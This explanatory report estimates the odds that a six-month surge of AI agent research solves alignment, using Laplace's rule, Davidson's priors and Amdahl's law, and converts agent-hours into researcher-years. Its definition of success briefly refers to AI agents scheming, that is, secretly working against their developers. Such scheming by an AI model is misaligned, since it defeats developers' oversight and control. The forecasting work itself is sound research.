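# Counting AI research labor as effort when estimating the odds of solving alignment

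## The question: do six months of AI labor equal decades of human effort?

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably do what people intend. Researchers have worked on it since about 2001 without solving it. Forecasters have no agreed list of remaining steps, so one way to estimate when someone will solve it is to treat the effort so far as a series of failed trials and ask how many more trials are coming. A trial here is the unit of time or effort that gets one chance of solving the problem.

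The choice of unit matters a great deal once AI systems do research themselves, because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can run in thousands of copies at once. A forecaster who counts each calendar year as one trial adds only half a trial for six months of this work, which hardly changes the estimate. A forecaster who counts researcher-years, each being one year of full-time work by a human researcher, or 2,000 hours, might have to add more trials for those six months than for the field's entire earlier history.

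### Laplace's rule of succession

The usual starting point for counting failures comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Dividing successes by observations gives a probability of 1, even after only three days. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that the same division gives a probability of zero for an invention nobody has yet made, however long one waits. Laplace instead assumed that every day has the same unknown probability p of a sunrise, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely before the first observation. This kind of starting belief is called a prior. After N sunrises in a row, the expected value of p is (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had also seen two imaginary earlier days, one with a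 sunrise and one without.

Davidson's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The report starts the count in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of the field of AI. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year. The chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

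Davidson did this calculation mainly to show its flaws. If all values of p are equally likely, the first trial has a 50% chance of success. Someone using the rule at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and an estimate that starts far too high is still too high after 64 failures. The results also depend on the length of a trial. The 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month, although nothing about AI research has changed.

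### First-trial probability, virtual successes and regime start

Davidson's repair keeps the idea of repeated trials and lets the forecaster set four inputs. One is the definition of a trial, which could be a calendar year, an amount of research labor or an amount of computing power. Of the other three, the most important by far is the first-trial probability: the chance of success that the forecaster gives to the first trial before seeing any failure. Write it as 1/N. In the standard version of the model, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials works out as

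m / (N + n + m − 1).

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule again, with a probability of 16/81 for the AGI case. Davidson's central choice is N = 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%, for the same 64 failures and 16 future years.

Davidson chose N by looking at how often similar projects succeed. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of hard computer science problems were solved within 20 years of effort, N should be 61, because 20/(61 + 19) is one quarter. His actual comparisons include notable mathematical conjectures, for which the research group AI Impacts found a yearly chance of resolution of about 1/170, and technologies that an established scientific field has set out to build. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He favors a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for a calendar year of AGI research and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his individual figures by a factor of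 three or more.

The number of virtual successes, which generalizes Laplace's imaginary sunrise, sets how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then with v virtual successes the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). For a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and sees 100 failures, one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200. Ten virtual successes lower it only to 1/110, which suits someone who was already very sure how hard the problem was. With 0.1, it drops to 1/1100, an overreaction to a run of failures that the forecaster should have found only mildly surprising. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The value 1 also has a practical advantage, because a first-trial probability of 1/N then means even odds of success within the first N − 1 trials.

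The regime start is the date or effort level from which failures count as evidence. The absence of AGI in 1650 is almost no evidence about how hard AGI is to build with computers. For alignment, the regime could start in 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, an early work on the subject. It could also start in about 2022, when most alignment researchers first had conversational language models to study, if earlier work doesn't count because it dealt with systems nobody could examine. The choice greatly changes a count of calendar years (25 failures or four) but has less effect on a count of effort, because the field has grown quickly. At a steady growth rate of 21% a year, roughly 60% of all the work ever done falls in the latest five years.

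Two weaknesses of the model matter especially for a short burst of research. First, it gives every trial the same chance of success, whereas real projects often need one step finished before the next can start. Davidson compared his model with versions that required several steps in sequence, and found that after a few decades the two agreed within a factor of two. But those versions included no information about how many steps remained, so they allowed for the possibility that only one was left. Their agreement with the model is therefore little reassurance if there is reason to think that many steps remain. Second, the model leaves out evidence about how close a field is to its goal. Davidson acknowledges that this makes its estimates of AGI too high in the near term, which includes a period as short as six months.

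### What would count as solving it

Counting failures requires an event that either has or has not happened. AGI is fairly close to such an event. Alignment is harder to define, and people who work on it describe the goal in different ways.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but considers the problem as a whole hard and unsolved. Getting good behavior from today's models is evidently easier than finding methods that would work for systems more capable than people. *Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty* sets out a range of scenarios from very easy to impossible and treats research as a way of covering more of them, so success comes in degrees. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the goal of an automated research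 program as a well-calibrated estimate of how likely the next generation of AI agent is to be free of scheming, that is, of secretly working against its developers. The estimated risk of scheming also has to be low.

A yes-or-no version of the question has to draw a line on these scales. One reasonable line is the point at which developers could build AI more capable than people and have good grounds for thinking the risk of losing control of it is very small. Anything short of that counts as failure, including work that halves the risk or rules out a bad approach. Success is also harder to confirm than the arrival of AGI. Few people would dispute for long whether a machine could do nearly all cognitive work, but a method for aligning very capable systems could look successful for years and still be wrong, so a recorded success may be a mistake.

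Alignment may also have no solution. In the basic model, the probability of eventual success approaches 100% as trials accumulate, whatever the first-trial probability. Davidson addressed the same problem for AGI by assigning an initial probability, 10% in his central case, to AGI being impossible. Someone applying the model to alignment would want to do the same, perhaps with a higher probability.

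### How much work people have already done

A forecaster who counts effort needs the cumulative total so far, but no one has kept a record of it. The most explicit estimate is in *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an Alignment Forum post by Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher. He puts the total since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. He counts both safety and alignment work, in companies, universities, government institutes and elsewhere, and includes part of the time of anyone who spends more than a quarter of their work on it.

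The figures are Fermi estimates, rough calculations built out of guessed components, and language models made them. Dearnaley asked versions of Claude and ChatGPT for the total several times, with these results:

| Model | Basis | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Narrow definition: full-time safety staff only | 5,000–7,500 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Mainly one published headcount | 3,500–7,900 |
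| Claude 4.6 | Mainly the same headcount | 3,800–12,600 |
| Claude Opus, first run | Headcount plus web research | 4,500–12,000 |
| Claude Opus, second run | Headcount plus web research | 5,300–8,700 |
| ChatGPT, first run | Headcount plus web research | 9,000–23,000 |
| ChatGPT, second run | Headcount plus web research | 12,000–26,000 |

Dearnaley took the lowest and highest values under the broad definition and added 100 to 1,200 person-years for research into how neural networks learn. The 10,000 figure is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the two most extreme answers, rather than an average of independent measurements. ChatGPT's higher range does not overlap with one of Claude's. The disagreement was mostly about how much to scale up the headcount to account for people it had missed, and Dearnaley could find no clear reason for it.

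That headcount comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which can also be used to check Claude's estimate by hand. McAleese found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical number had grown by about 21% a year. If that growth was steady, the technical total up to 2025 is 600 × (1 + 1/1.21 + 1/1.21² + …), or about 3,500 researcher-years. The same calculation for non-technical work, with growth of 30% a year, adds about 2,200. The sum of 5,700 is within the range Claude gave for the narrow definition, so Claude's arithmetic was at least reasonable. This doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because both calculations start from the same list of organizations.

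McAleese's list leaves out academics and company researchers who do relevant work outside organizations known for safety, so it may undercount researchers. But his growth curve assumes each organization has had its present staff since it was founded, which can inflate the totals for earlier years and gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. The 10,000 figure looks defensible for safety research broadly understood, but it is probably too high for technical alignment work alone, since it is nearly three times the estimate based on headcount.

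Even a correct total would combine person-years that differ in how much they achieve. A reader of Dearnaley's post objected that a person-year in the 2020s achieves more than one in the 1800s because tools are better and communication is faster. Dearnaley agreed but said his guess about how much of the problem remains rests mostly on the last five years, which already had those advantages. The objection applies to his comparisons with older projects. He estimates that steam engine safety took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that the Apollo program, including the rocketry that led up to it, took about 3.5 million. Another 15,000 researcher-years could plausibly solve a problem the size of steam engine safety, but would be less than 1% of the effort needed for one the size of Apollo.

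### Thirty thousand agents for six months

Suppose people have put 10,000 researcher-years into alignment since 2001, and 30,000 AI agents work on it for six months. If each agent did as much as one human researcher in the same period, the agents would supply 15,000 researcher-years, one and a half times the human total. The number of agents is hypothetical, and the feasible number depends on how many a laboratory's hardware can run at once.

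Laplace's rule can give very different odds depending on whether effort is counted in calendar years or researcher-years. With 25 failed calendar years and another half a year to come, the chance of a solution during the surge is about 2%. With 10,000 failed researcher-years and 15,000 more to come, it is 15,000/25,001, or 60%. Replacing the 10,000 with the low end of Dearnaley's range for past effort raises the chance to 81%, while using the high end lowers it to 36%.

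The 60% figure is not credible because it assumes that a single researcher had an even chance of solving alignment in the first year anyone tried. If the first-trial probability is instead 1 in 100,000, which means even odds after about 100,000 researcher-years, the surge has a 12% chance of success. Counting calendar years gives a far lower figure. Under Davidson's central assumption for AGI, 25 years of failure lower the annual probability from 1/300 to 1/325, so half a year has about a 0.15% chance.

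A forecaster who thinks they know how far along the field is would reason differently. Dearnaley guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done. If progress were proportional to effort, another 15,000 researcher-years would bring it to between 25% and 50%, so the work would not be finished in the six months. Epoch AI says that knowing what fraction of the work is complete is a reason not to use the trial model. Dearnaley's estimate is a gut feeling, though, and the case for the trial model is strongest for people who distrust such feelings, including their own.

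Every version of the researcher-year calculation also assumes that six months of an agent's work is worth half a researcher-year. The true value could be higher, since agents can work nights and weekends, or close to zero, if their work is poor or nobody can tell whether it is right.

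## How a surge of effort becomes a number of trials

Suppose for now that six months of an agent's work is worth half a researcher-year, so that 30,000 agents add 15,000 researcher-years to the 10,000 that people have already spent. A forecaster still has to decide how many trials this surge counts as. It could be half a trial, 92 trials or 15,000 trials, depending on how the forecaster defines a trial, and the forecaster has to count the failures so far in the same unit.

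### From one trial to many

The earlier formula for the chance of success within m more trials comes from multiplying the chances of failure. With one virtual success and f for the first-trial probability (1/N above), the next trial after n failures fails with probability (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f + n). If that trial fails, the one after it fails with probability (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1), and so on. In the product of m such fractions, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. What is left, (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f − 1 + n + m), is the chance that all m trials fail. The chance of at least one success is therefore

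m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

The prior gave even odds of success within the first 1/f − 1 trials. After n failed trials, the formula for the odds of success in m new ones divides m by (1/f − 1) + n + m. A surge matters only if m is large compared with the other two amounts. For someone whose prior gave even odds of success by today, 1/f − 1 equals n, and the formula becomes m/(2n + m), which depends only on the ratio of new trials to old ones.

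### Years, researcher-years and percentages

Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in cumulative effort, rather than as a calendar year or a single researcher-year. Under this definition, going from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is going from 10,000 to 10,100.

Because the 1% increases compound, a rise in cumulative effort from R₁ to R₂ contains ln(R₂/R₁)/ln(1.01) trials. A doubling therefore contains 0.693/0.00995, or about 70 trials. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 and going from 10,000 to 20,000 each count as about 70 trials, although the second takes a hundred times as much work. Davidson uses steps of 0.01% rather than 1% in his calculations, but the results stay the same because the first-trial probability shrinks along with the step.

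When a field grows steadily, counting 1% increases in cumulative effort is much like counting years. If the number of researchers grows at a constant exponential rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at that rate too, as Davidson explains in a footnote, so each year contains the same number of trials. At 21% a year, McAleese's growth rate for technical AI safety, each year contains about 19 trials. The two ways of counting give different results when growth changes abruptly, as it does in a surge.

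### The 1% rule and Jones's equation

Davidson derives his definition from a model of research progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Then the speed of progress is

dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if φ is positive and make further discoveries harder if it is negative, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first.

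Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives A^(1−φ)/(1−φ) on the left. On the right it gives δR, where R is cumulative effort. Solving for A gives

A = [(1−φ) δ R]^(1/(1−φ)).

Technology is therefore a power function of cumulative effort, so a 1% rise in R raises A by a fixed percentage, however large R already is. With φ = 0.5, the exponent is 2, and 1% more effort yields 2.01% more technology. With φ = −1, the exponent is one half, and 1% more effort yields about 0.5% more technology.

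The first of the argument's two assumptions is that φ is below 1. The evidence for this comes from economic history. During the 20th century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the rate of technological growth stayed roughly constant. If φ were 1 or above, growth should have sped up as the number of researchers rose. If φ were exactly 1, each researcher-year would add a fixed percentage to A, and a single researcher-year would be the right unit to count as a trial. Davidson sees no empirical support for that value.

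The other assumption is that each 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing what researchers are looking for. Davidson acknowledges that this is a substantial claim, since one could instead assign the same chance to each fixed absolute increase in A. He chooses percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spans several orders of magnitude, and because successive 1% improvements seem to him to involve similar amounts of real progress.

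For alignment, both assumptions rest on analogy. The evidence about φ comes from whole economies and large industries, and alignment has no agreed measure of progress that could stand in for A. The equation also treats ten researchers working side by side for a year as equal to one working for ten years. Davidson notes that raising L to a power below 1 would account for diminishing returns to parallel work. He leaves this out because it would slow AI research and ordinary research alike, so his comparison between them would not change. That reason doesn't apply to a surge, where far more workers than the field has ever had start at the same time.

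### What the change did to the AGI forecast

Davidson found that under Laplace's rule, defining a trial as one researcher-year instead of one calendar year raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%. His preferred definition raised his central estimate only from 4% to 8%.

He took 4.3% a year as the growth rate of a typical research field, based on the average growth in the effective number of US researchers between 1930 and 2014. He then chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at this rate would get the same forecast under either definition of a trial. AI research had been growing faster, at about 11% a year judging by peer-reviewed papers. A year of 11% growth contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth, so the 64 years of failure count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years up to 2036 count as 40. With a first-trial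 probability of 1/300 for a typical year, the chance of success by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

The estimate doubled because AI research was growing unusually fast, and the result is sensitive to the growth rates. If AI research had grown by 3% a year, the estimate would have dropped to about 3%, and with 21% growth it would have reached 11%. If typical fields grow at 8.6% a year, the high end of his data, AI research was less exceptional and the estimate is about 5%.

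In an appendix, Davidson compares his definition with two others based on research labor. One, the single researcher-year, allows for no diminishing returns, and he considers it unreasonable. In a field that grows exponentially, it concentrates the probability of success around one period, as if the forecaster knew that AGI would take about 50 years rather than 30 or 70. It also keeps the forecaster from becoming pessimistic after a long run of failure. If effort grows by 21% a year, next year's work always equals 21% of everything done before, so the chance of success next year settles at about 17% and stays there even after a thousand years of failure.

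The other alternative defines a trial as a 1% increase in the number of researchers at work in a given year. The number of trials in a year then rises with the logarithm of that year's workforce. Adding people within a year brings diminishing returns, but work from earlier years doesn't reduce the value of this year's work. Davidson thinks the resulting forecasts look plausible but finds less theoretical justification for this definition.

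### The surge under each definition

A fair comparison between definitions of a trial needs priors that treat the past in the same way. One convention is to choose each first-trial probability so that a forecaster in 2001 would have given alignment a 50% chance of being solved by now. The failure so far is then equally surprising under every definition. This convention provides no evidence about how hard alignment is.

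Under the 1% definition, the count has to start from a positive amount of effort, because a rise from zero contains infinitely many 1% increases. Davidson therefore assumes that people had done a little AI research before 1956. Here the count starts at one researcher-year, so the rise from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years contains 926 trials, and the rise from 10,000 to 25,000 contains 92.

| Trial | Failures so far | Trials in the surge | Chance of solving alignment |
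|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 25 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1% increase in cumulative effort | 926 | 92 | 5% |
| Researcher-year | 10,000 | 15,000 | 43% |

These figures are undiscounted and assume that AI attempts succeed as often as human ones. The later worked estimate for a six-month surge applies the discounts and covers how much weight each definition deserves.

The results differ by a factor of more than forty because the surge is 2% of the calendar time people have spent on alignment so far, 10% of the 1% increases and 150% of the researcher-years. In the 1% count, the surge equals almost five years of the field's growth at 21% a year. That seems a natural reading for someone who thinks labor matters but has diminishing returns. Davidson's alternative, based on the yearly number of researchers, gives about 2% if the workforce has grown by 21% a year to about 1,900 people, the size implied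 by a total of 10,000 researcher-years.

One can also follow his procedure for AGI and start from a 1/300 chance of success in a typical year of research. If typical fields grow at 4.3%, the 25 years of alignment research count as 113 typical years and the surge counts as 22, which gives 22/(299 + 113 + 22), or 5%. This matches the figure in the table partly by luck, since the two calculations use different priors. If typical fields grow at 8.6%, the result is 3%.

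The 43% depends heavily on the prior. Expecting even odds only after 100,000 researcher-years gives the 12% already calculated, and expecting them only after a million gives 1.5%. Under the 1% definition, the chance falls only from 5% to about 4% in both cases, because ten times as much effort adds just 231 trials. So counting researcher-years is not always more optimistic, since with the million-researcher-year prior it gives the surge a lower chance than the 1% definition does.

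The 1% count is much more sensitive to the regime start. Half of its 926 failures fall within the first 100 researcher-years, when the field was a handful of people, and it seems odd to give them as much weight as all the later failures. If the count starts at 100 researcher-years and the prior still gives even odds by now, the surge has a 9% chance of solving alignment. Starting at 1,000 raises this to 17%.

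Starting the count in 2022 raises the same difficulty for every definition, because at 21% annual growth, people had already done about 4,700 of the 10,000 researcher-years by then. The forecaster can keep the first-trial probabilities from the table above and drop the earlier failures, or choose new probabilities that give even odds between 2022 and now.

| Trial | Start in 2001 | Start in 2022, same first-trial probability | Start in 2022, even odds by now |
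|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% increase in cumulative effort | 5% | 8% | 38% |
| Researcher-year | 43% | 49% | 58% |

The last column reflects optimism more than evidence. It assumes even odds by now, counted from 2022, which means having believed in 2022 that alignment would probably take about four years. A forecaster with no reason to believe that should use the middle column, in which the later start makes only a moderate difference. People who think the earlier work was worthless can also leave it out of cumulative effort, as well as out of the failures. The surge then multiplies a smaller total, about 5,300 researcher-years, by 3.8, and with even odds by now the 1% count gives 7%.

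### The case for counting in proportions

The main argument for proportional counting is that nobody knows how much work alignment needs. For someone who can't say whether it needs 20,000 researcher-years or two million, it is more natural to give every doubling of effort a similar chance of solving it. They have little reason to give the stretch from 10,000 to 20,000 ten times the chance of the stretch from 1,000 to 2,000 just because it is ten times as long.

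*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* turns this into a formal argument. If we know nothing about the scale of the effort required, our prior should have no built-in scale, which makes it a power law. After some unsuccessful effort, the total effort required then has a Pareto distribution, and the chance of success depends only on the factor by which effort grows. If that factor is c, the chance is 1 − c^(−α). A small α means a thick tail, or a good chance that the problem needs vastly more work than people have done.

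For the surge, c is 2.5. With α = 1 the chance is 60%, the same as Laplace's rule gives for researcher-years. The two match because, as Davidson points out, the Pareto distribution with α = 1 is Laplace's rule with infinitely small trials. The chance is 37% with α = 0.5, and between 4% and 5% with α = 0.05. Ignorance of scale therefore supports thinking in terms of ratios, but it doesn't determine whether the surge has a 5% or a 60% chance. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* leaves α open and suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved.

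Davidson's definition is equivalent to treating α as unknown and estimating it from the record. If every 1% increase in total effort has the same chance of success, the total effort needed for success has a Pareto distribution, and that chance determines α. Going from one researcher-year to 10,000 takes more than 13 doublings, and 13 failed doublings suggest that α is small. With the prior used above, the estimate is about 0.05. The regime start matters so much because a forecaster who discards the early doublings has less evidence that α is small.

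Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that before anyone knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Going from 10,000 to 25,000 researcher-years would then have the same expected benefit as going from 4,000 to 10,000, which took the field about five years at its recent growth rate. He extended the claim to whole areas with many dissimilar problems, calling it the "law of logarithmic returns". This second version suits people who think success in alignment comes in degrees, but it describes the total benefit of the work and doesn't give the probability that the whole problem gets solved.

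One can also apply the idea directly to risk. Suppose each doubling of quality-adjusted cumulative effort removes between 5% and 10% of the remaining risk from misaligned AI. The surge is 1.3 doublings, so it would remove between 7% and 13%. These rates are assumptions, but this kind of estimate doesn't need a single moment at which the problem counts as solved.

Not every problem has logarithmic returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard. Each load takes roughly the same effort to haul away, so progress is linear in effort. Other problems follow different curves, and some, such as teleportation, may have no solution at all. If alignment turned out to be mostly a long list of known tasks, each needing a certain number of hours, progress on it would also be linear, and researcher-years would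 be the right unit for measuring the remaining work. At present people disagree about what the tasks are, which favors proportional counting. The choice still rests on a judgment about what kind of problem alignment is, since no data on alignment itself bear on it.

### Does every trial have the same chance?

All these calculations assume that the true chance of success is the same on every trial. The forecaster's estimate falls as failures accumulate, but only because the forecaster is learning what that fixed chance is. Critics object that early attempts at an invention usually have no chance because the necessary knowledge and materials don't exist yet. Once they do, success can become likely quite suddenly.

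Thousands of people in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making a light bulb, because they had neither a source of electric current nor a theory of electricity. In the 19th century, inventors built lamps that worked but burned out quickly or cost too much, and they kept improving them for decades. Edison's laboratory then tested thousands of plant materials in search of a better filament. Assuming that each attempt has an equal chance of success is fair for that last search but poor for the whole history of electric lighting.

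The objection can raise or lower an estimate of the odds of solving alignment. If researchers could achieve little before they had capable systems to study, their early failures are almost no evidence about later attempts, and a surge that begins now has better odds than the record suggests. If some essential idea or tool is still missing, 15,000 researcher-years could have almost no chance of success until someone supplies it.

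Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. One of his replies is that a forecaster can start counting later, once success has had time to become possible. He admits that this is only a partial answer, because the chance of success would rise gradually rather than jump from zero on a particular date.

His more general reply is that the forecast doesn't depend on dividing effort into trials. A forecaster could instead state directly how likely it is that the problem needs any given amount of effort. Davidson's formula describes one family of such distributions. He expects that a different family would change the answer by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about how hard the problem looked at the start, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow. He compared his formula with a distribution in which the forecaster learns nothing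 from failure, so the chance of success never falls. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.2%. With 1/100, it rose from 8.9% to 15%.

Applying the same check to the surge, with the first-trial probabilities from the first table, raises the calendar-year figure from 1% to 2%, the 1% figure from 5% to 9% and the researcher-year figure from 43% to 78%. Davidson's factor of two therefore roughly holds, and the choice of trial matters far more than the shape of the distribution. But he calls his argument inconclusive and mentions an exception for models that single out the period in question as especially promising or unpromising. He thinks such a model would be unreasonable for AGI between 2020 and 2036, given how little his approach assumes about the field. Such a model is harder to dismiss for a surge of AI labor, because the new researchers,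 their tools and the systems they study would all differ from what came before.

The models that require several separate achievements are reassuring only while the forecaster has no idea how many are left. Davidson also calculated the odds for a known number, using Laplace's rule and assuming 64 years of failure on each achievement. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one achievement is left, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are. Over a century the drop is proportionally smaller, from 61% with one left to 22% with three, because there is time to finish them all.

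The same applies to a six-month surge. Suppose alignment needs two more independent breakthroughs, and each has the odds in the first table even with the whole surge working on both. The odds of achieving both are then 18% rather than 43% if effort is counted in researcher-years, and about 0.2% rather than 5% if it is counted in 1% increases. This assumes that researchers learn nothing about how hard one part is from solving the other, which Davidson himself considers fairly unrealistic.

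## Converting agent-hours into researcher-years

The figure of 15,000 researcher-years for the surge comes from counting each of 30,000 agents as one full-time researcher for half a year, a convention nobody has tested. Computers record agent-hours, and one agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. A forecaster can convert these into researcher-years by counting the hours directly, by comparing what agents and people cost, by estimating how long people would have needed for the same tasks, or by measuring how much faster a whole research team works with agents than without them. For the same 30,000 agents, these methods give estimates from about 1,000 to about 66,000 researcher-years.

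### Hours run

An agent that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year, or about 4.4 researcher-years of 2,000 hours each. Thirty thousand such agents running for six months work about 131 million hours, or 66,000 researcher-years. If the estimate that people have done 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work since 2001 is right, the agents would do more than six times as much.

Running time is easy to record, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people had worked. Anthropic's agents overtook its employees in hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were running for six times as many hours as the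 employees worked, according to a company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The two ratios aren't comparable, because OpenAI's covers its research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, while Anthropic's study also covers staff such as lawyers and salespeople.

An agent may also be idle while it runs. Business Today reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a weaker version of this finding, that waiting for people accounts for 80% of the delays in a session. If Business Today's version is right and the logged hours include the waiting, the 66,000 researcher-years fall to about 13,000.

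Even a busy agent-hour has no fixed relation to an hour of human work. An agent may write in ten minutes a program that would take a person all day, or spend all night on an idea that an experienced researcher would have dropped within a few hours. Counting agent-hours can therefore overstate or understate the equivalent human work. The count is a fair measure of how much work a company delegates. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also interprets the 3.1 figure this way, and warns against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace.

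### Cost

Another approach is to divide spending on agents by the cost of employing a researcher. The economic argument for this is that a laboratory that spends sensibly will keep buying agent time until the last dollar spent on agents produces about as much research as the last dollar spent on staff. Its spending would then reflect how much agents are worth to the people who know most about them.

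OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of AI computation a day in mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. If we assume, only for illustration, that a researcher costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the median researcher has more than 0.3 researcher-years of AI help per year and the 90th-percentile researcher has more than 3.5.

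One price for alignment work comes from a study of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments. They used about 800 hours and $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour. At this rate, running 30,000 agents continuously for six months would cost about $3 billion, the price of roughly 6,000 researcher-years.

But prices change much faster than the value of research. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling by a factor of 13 a year. If the same 30,000 agents did the same work a year later at a thirteenth of the price, this method would credit them with about 450 researcher-years instead of 6,000. The economic argument also applies only to the last dollar spent. When agents are cheap, most of their work may be worth far more than it costs. A company that pays its own computing costs rather than the customer price may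 also be spending much less than these figures suggest.

### The human time that finished tasks would have taken

A forecaster could instead add up how long people would have needed for the tasks that agents complete, ignoring how long the agents run and what they cost. An agent that finished eight human-hours of useful work every working day would count as one researcher. This is the assumption behind the figure of 15,000.

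METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly uses human time to describe how difficult a task a model can handle. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish such tasks in much less than 16 hours. The human times come only from people who succeeded, so they leave out the hours that others spent before giving up.

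That omission matters for alignment because the 10,000 researcher-years of past work include dead ends, meetings and failed experiments. If only half of a typical researcher's year goes into tasks that end in a finished result, an agent that completes 2,000 human-hours of tasks has done two researcher-years of work. In this respect, counting finished tasks understates what agents contribute.

Other errors inflate the count, such as crediting agents with all the work on tasks that people helped them finish. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long people would have needed for the tasks its researchers gave to agents, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and it doesn't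 say how much human time the interventions took. If a researcher spends an hour correcting an agent on a six-hour task, the agent saves at most five hours.

A second error comes from counting work that people would never have done. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, work that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have fixed only the worst errors rather than assign an engineer to the task for four years. The fixes were useful, but likely less valuable than four years of work that a person would have chosen to do.

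Working three times as fast doesn't make someone's work three times as valuable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed gains to exceed value gains, and sees tentative reasons to doubt even the value estimates.

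Agents also mostly do tasks that someone can specify in advance. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. If alignment depends on somebody finding the right question, adding up the human time for coding and analysis could give a very large total that leaves out the most important work.

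### The speed-up of the whole research process

Measuring research progress as a whole reduces all these problems. If a team with agents makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, the agents have contributed about as much as a second team of the same size. This measure already accounts for waiting, human corrections, failed attempts and work of little value.

It also reveals a limit that counting agents misses. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of human work, and AI can do 80 of them instantly. The other 20 days remain, so the team can finish five projects in the time it used to need for one. Ten times as many agents would make no difference, because the 80 days already take no time. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

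1 / (1 − p + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law. With p = 0.8 and s = 10, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. However large s becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 5 for p = 0.8, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95. Anthropic says it has seen a clear example of this in its own work, where human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing most of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

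The limit for alignment depends on how many people work in the field. About 1,900 people, as implied by the 10,000 total and 21% growth, supply 950 researcher-years in six months. Making them five times as fast adds another 3,800 researcher-years, however many agents are running. Adding 15,000 researcher-years would require making them nearly 17 times as fast, so AI would have to do at least 94% of the work.

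The limit can change, though. A laboratory could hire more people for the tasks AI can't do, or replace some careful judgment with many more experiments. AI systems may also learn to do the remaining tasks. In an Anthropic comparison reported by gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If agents could do all of alignment research without people, this limit would disappear, but the time experiments take would still be a limit.

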